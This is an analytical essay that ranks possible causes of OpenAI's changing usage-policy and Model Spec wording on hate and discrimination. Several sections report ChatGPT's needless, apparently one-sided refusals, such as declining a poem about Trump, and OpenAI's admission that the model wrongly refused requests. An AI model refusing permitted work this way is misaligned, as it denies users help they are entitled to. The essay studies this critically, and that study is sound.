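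A proposed cause is more convincing if OpenAI gave it as a reason, it came before the change, and it explains the words OpenAI added or removed. Few of the likely causes meet all three conditions.

### Wider access and automated enforcement

OpenAI needed clearer rules once its staff no longer checked every product before launch. If that is why OpenAI defined hate, the definitions should have appeared around the time it widened access or ended review, and they should be precise enough for a classifier to apply.

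The dates fit this explanation well. OpenAI published its first known clause on hate on 15 November 2021, three days before it removed the API waitlist. It published the list of eight protected attributes in August 2022, about eleven weeks before developers could launch products without waiting for approval. The list's form also fits, because a closed list is precise enough to use for labeling training data. OpenAI's stated reasons are compatible with the explanation too. It said in its November 2022 changelog entry that automated and manual monitoring would replace registration.

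OpenAI may instead have adopted a list like those already in common use. By 2022 the large social media platforms named similar attributes in their rules, and Solaiman and Dennison had compiled their list of 21 entries at OpenAI in 2021, while staff were still reviewing applications. This explains the choice of attributes better than automation does, but not why OpenAI first published a definition in August 2022, after two years without one. Most likely, OpenAI needed a list because of automation and took much of its content from existing lists.

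Automated detection does not explain the later changes to the usage policies. OpenAI relied heavily on it in 2025, yet removed wording on hate from the policy that year. The classifier's definitions don't bind users, so they gave OpenAI no reason to drop the prohibition.

### One policy for all products

OpenAI has twice said it rewrote its usage policies to combine rules. In February 2023 it merged its use-case and content policies, and in October 2025 it introduced a "universal set of policies" for all its products and services. By then the rules had to cover ChatGPT, the API, AI agents and a video app with a social feed.

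A merger like this should remove rules that apply to only one product, and the October rewrite did remove the separate lists for developers and for people who build GPTs. But the bans on promoting hatred and on discrimination were in the four rules that already applied to every user, so OpenAI could have kept them in a universal policy. The merger therefore explains the layout of the 2025 text and much of its brevity, but not why OpenAI deleted these two bans.

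*OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, from the American law firm Baker Donelson, suggests a different motive for the rewrite, describing it as essentially an attempt to limit liability for what the models write. This fits the new clause requiring a licensed professional to be involved in legal and medical advice. It is a less convincing explanation for the changes to the hate rules, because a company worried about liability would have little obvious reason to permit more hateful content.

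An oversight is also unlikely, since the drafters were evidently thinking about hate when they wrote "hate-based violence" and chose to mention it only as a form of violence. They may have believed that the bans on threats, harassment and violence already covered the serious cases, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

### Complaints about bias and needless refusals

American conservatives began accusing ChatGPT of political bias about two months after its release. According to Vice's *Conservatives panicking about AI bias years too late*, the accusations spread after the magazine National Review complained that the chatbot would not explain why drag queen story hour, where drag performers read to children, was bad. Vice argued that experts had been warning about biased AI for years, mainly because of its effects on minorities.

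*Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) reported that ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes, on the ground that it did not produce partisan content, but praised Joe Biden in verse as "a leader with a heart so true". A tweet about the bias had 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump*. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, called the matter "a serious concern". Some critics believed that OpenAI's employees had deliberately built in the refusals.

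OpenAI replied on 16 February 2023 with the blog post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). It accepted that many of the complaints were valid, and said ChatGPT wrongly refused some requests and answered others it should have refused. OpenAI's guidelines instructed reviewers not to favour any political group, so the company described any remaining biases as "bugs, not features". It explained that training on reviewers' ratings can produce unintended behaviour.

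In the post, OpenAI also promised to improve the model's default behaviour, let users customise it within limits set by society, and seek public input on both the defaults and the limits. It warned that customisation would mean allowing answers that other people, including its own staff, might strongly disagree with.

The post had other causes besides political criticism. Bass (2023), in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone that its maker just publicly promised*, connected it with a series of reports about factual errors and inappropriate conversations. But the accusations of bias clearly had some influence, because OpenAI chose to publish the part of its reviewer guidelines on political and controversial topics with the post.

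The controversy probably did not change the wording on hate at the time. The guidelines are dated July 2022, and OpenAI updated them that December, shortly after ChatGPT's launch (Kopytoff, 2023, *'I can't answer that'*). OpenAI had therefore probably written the ban on hate "based on a protected characteristic" before the controversy led it to publish the rule. The merged usage policy, dated the day before the blog post, still prohibited generating hateful content. A rule about protected attributes does not apply to a poem about Trump. It is more relevant to the request about drag queen story hour, because a model trained to avoid hate based on sexual orientation might wrongly refuse to criticise such an event.

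### "Intellectual freedom" in 2025

Two years later, OpenAI made reducing refusals an explicit aim. When it announced the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI committed to "intellectual freedom", which it defined as letting people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". It wrote that no idea was inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model did not cause significant harm.

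If this aim shaped the clause on hate, the clause should allow plenty of discussion and prohibit little. It does allow plenty of discussion. It lets the model depict hateful content for criticism, analysis or education, and the October 2025 version encourages the model to help with the harmless part of a request. The March 2025 decision to allow hateful symbols in some images is also consistent with this aim.

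The second half is wrong, because the same release replaced a default that developers could switch off with a ban that neither developers nor users could override.

A change in the Spec's purpose may explain this. OpenAI intended the new version to cover every reason for the model to refuse a request. General advice to discourage hate was too vague for that, and without a definite prohibition the model would have had no clear reason to refuse to write a racist pamphlet.

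OpenAI may also have wanted to protect its reputation. In the February 2025 Spec, it listed protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" as one of its goals. Racist abuse from ChatGPT would embarrass the company even if it injured nobody, which might be why the ban on hate has the highest authority level, alongside rules against physical danger. This is an inference, since OpenAI did not connect the goal to the ban.

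Solaiman and Dennison had already included majority groups in 2021, before critics called ChatGPT "woke". OpenAI's later examples that protect Christians and white people may therefore not be a response to that criticism, though they would help the company show that its rules were even-handed.

OpenAI's commitment to intellectual freedom, repeated in the introduction to the October 2025 usage policies, is the best available explanation for why it deleted the ban on promoting hatred. But the commitment applies to the whole policy, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI also deleted the ban on discrimination. People had complained that ChatGPT wouldn't discuss certain subjects. They hadn't complained about being barred from discrimination such as rejecting tenants because of their race.

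### The executive order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order directing federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires factual accuracy and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" prohibits manipulating answers to favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

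The order defines DEI broadly to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often people of different races or sexes appear in a model's output, using concepts such as "transgenderism" and systemic racism, and discriminating based on race or sex. One of its examples is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in images.

A company can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the judgments built into its model, for instance through the system prompt or specifications. If the company breaks its contract and doesn't correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

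The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to issue guidance, which came about three weeks late, on 11 December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, instructed agencies to request at least four things from a vendor:

- the acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or data, such as a system card
- resources that help people use the product properly
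- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

Agencies may ask for more, including which types of output the vendor's filters restrict and how the model performed in bias tests. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) put the guidance into effect at the department in May.

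The guidance is less political than the order. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compared the guidance to the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts and noted that "woke" appears only in the order's title. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had said earlier that the order mainly targeted DEI.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to take the order into account, since it wants government customers. It also had time to react, because the earliest known copy of the new usage policy dates from about ten weeks after the order. The December guidance came too late to influence that text, and the wording on hate in the usage policies has not changed since.

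The content of the rules offers little evidence that the order or the guidance prompted OpenAI's changes. Neither mentions hate speech. The order opposes discrimination based on race or sex, so a company that wanted to please the administration had a reason to keep its ban on discrimination, but OpenAI deleted its ban.

The Model Spec is also hard to explain by political pressure. Its clause on hate listed the same attributes in October 2025 as in February, including gender and sexual orientation. Between those dates OpenAI added the example in which the model must be willing to criticise conversion therapy for gay and trans people. An editor trying to satisfy an order against "transgenderism" would be unlikely to have included that example.

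OpenAI had also dealt with one of the order's complaints before Trump signed it by testing its image generator for unwanted changes of race. It was already publishing the Model Spec, the kind of specification that companies can disclose to show compliance.

Politics could have influenced OpenAI even without an order. Trump returned to office about three weeks before OpenAI announced its commitment to intellectual freedom, and the company may have expected the new administration to welcome that commitment. But OpenAI had already promised fewer needless refusals and more customisation in February 2023, when Biden was president. Only the timing links federal politics to the rules on hate, and no particular change in those rules can be attributed to the order or the guidance.

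### The 2025 public-input study

OpenAI partly kept a 2023 promise by asking members of the public to judge sample answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published on 27 August, reports results from about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All participants could read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

Without reading the Model Spec, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests on subjects where people's values differ. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, one by GPT-4o and three that OpenAI generated to represent different opinions. According to a later OpenAI post, they then rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (the model should strongly avoid this) to 10. They could also add their own criteria.

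OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. On average, its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI compared the answers in pairs, as its list of limitations suggests, random rankings would have agreed about half the time. The model that did the ranking had also been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than the Spec. Participants also did not vote on the rules themselves, and there is no sign that OpenAI asked them which groups a ban on hate should protect.

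OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. In the other, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. Staff then reviewed the proposals and rejected some. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

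The study may well be the source of the conversion-therapy example. OpenAI titled the example "Condemnation of pseudo-scientific practice" and added a note that such practices can be critiqued, which matches one of the study's main areas of disagreement. The dates also fit, because OpenAI said in August that the next Spec would include changes from the study. In its notes on the September version, OpenAI credited the process with improvements to "Stay in bounds", the section that contains the clause on hate.

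The form of the change also supports this explanation. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt public proposals that affected its highest-ranking rules. It could still adopt an example that clarified such a rule without altering it.

However, the example's link to the study is unconfirmed. Employees could have noticed models refusing to criticise conversion therapy and added the example themselves, especially as the answer it marks as wrong is a bare refusal. The example could also date from the April 2025 version, before OpenAI published the study. In that case, it might still have come from the public, because OpenAI had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people by February and said they had influenced some of that month's changes.

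The study accounts for at most one example. The list of protected attributes did not change, and OpenAI said it replaced flat refusals with partial help because of its new "safe completion" approach.

### Local law

OpenAI has to obey different laws on hate speech in different countries. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (last updated 29 July 2026) explains how the company complies with a British law that imposes duties on online services. OpenAI says it protects all users from harmful content that violates its policies, including content the Act recognises as harmful to children. A note at the end of the page lists types of content harmful to children, including hate speech, bullying and dangerous challenges.

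The page implies that at least some hate speech still violates OpenAI's policies, although by then the usage policies had gone nine months without a general rule against it. OpenAI may be relying on its ban on harassment or on unpublished instructions for reviewers. The page is evidence that OpenAI still moderates hate speech in Britain, but not that British law influenced the wording of the rules.

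If the Act had shaped the usage policies, its influence would probably be clearest in the section on minors. Several of that section's prohibitions resemble items on the British list, such as those on graphic violence, dangerous challenges and shaming children for their bodies. The British list also includes hate speech, but OpenAI's section does not.

The Model Spec's list matches the Act more closely. The Act's definition of abusive content harmful to children lists race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability and gender reassignment. The Spec lists the first five in the same order, with "gender" in place of "sex". This could be a coincidence, because these attributes appear in so many other lists and OpenAI left out gender reassignment.

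OpenAI can also follow local law without rewriting its rules on hate. Under a separate clause in the October 2025 Spec, the model should obey the law where it is deployed, so a German law against incitement could restrict an answer in Germany. If the law requires it to leave out something the Spec would otherwise allow, the model must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

### The causes in order of evidence

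The ranking below covers the wording on hate and the deleted ban on discrimination. For the rules on classifying people, local law would rank first, because OpenAI copied most of them from the EU's AI Act.

| Rank | Cause | What it explains best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wider access and automated enforcement | The 2021 clause on hate and the eight attributes of 2022 | Strong: the dates, the wording and OpenAI's reasons fit |
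| 2 | Complaints about needless refusals | The exceptions and more helpful answers in the 2025 Model Spec | Moderate: OpenAI gave this reason, but it also made the ban stricter |
| 3 | Public input | The conversion-therapy example | Moderate, but for one example only |
| 4 | Merging of products | The layout of the 2023 and 2025 usage policies | Strong for the layout, weak for the deletions |
| 5 | Local law | Possibly the choice of attributes in the Model Spec | Weak: the lists are similar, but so are many others |
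| 6 | US federal politics | No particular change | Timing only |

Complaints rank above public input because they account for more of the text, although the study's evidence is more specific. Accusations of political bias would rank lower on their own. They clearly prompted OpenAI's reply in 2023, but the rule on hate that OpenAI published with it was probably already several months old.

The October 2025 deletions are the hardest change to explain. Intellectual freedom is a plausible reason for dropping the ban on promoting hatred, but none of the six causes is a good reason for dropping the ban on discrimination. OpenAI may have thought its rules on profiling and high-stakes decisions made that ban unnecessary, although those rules cover only some of the same cases.
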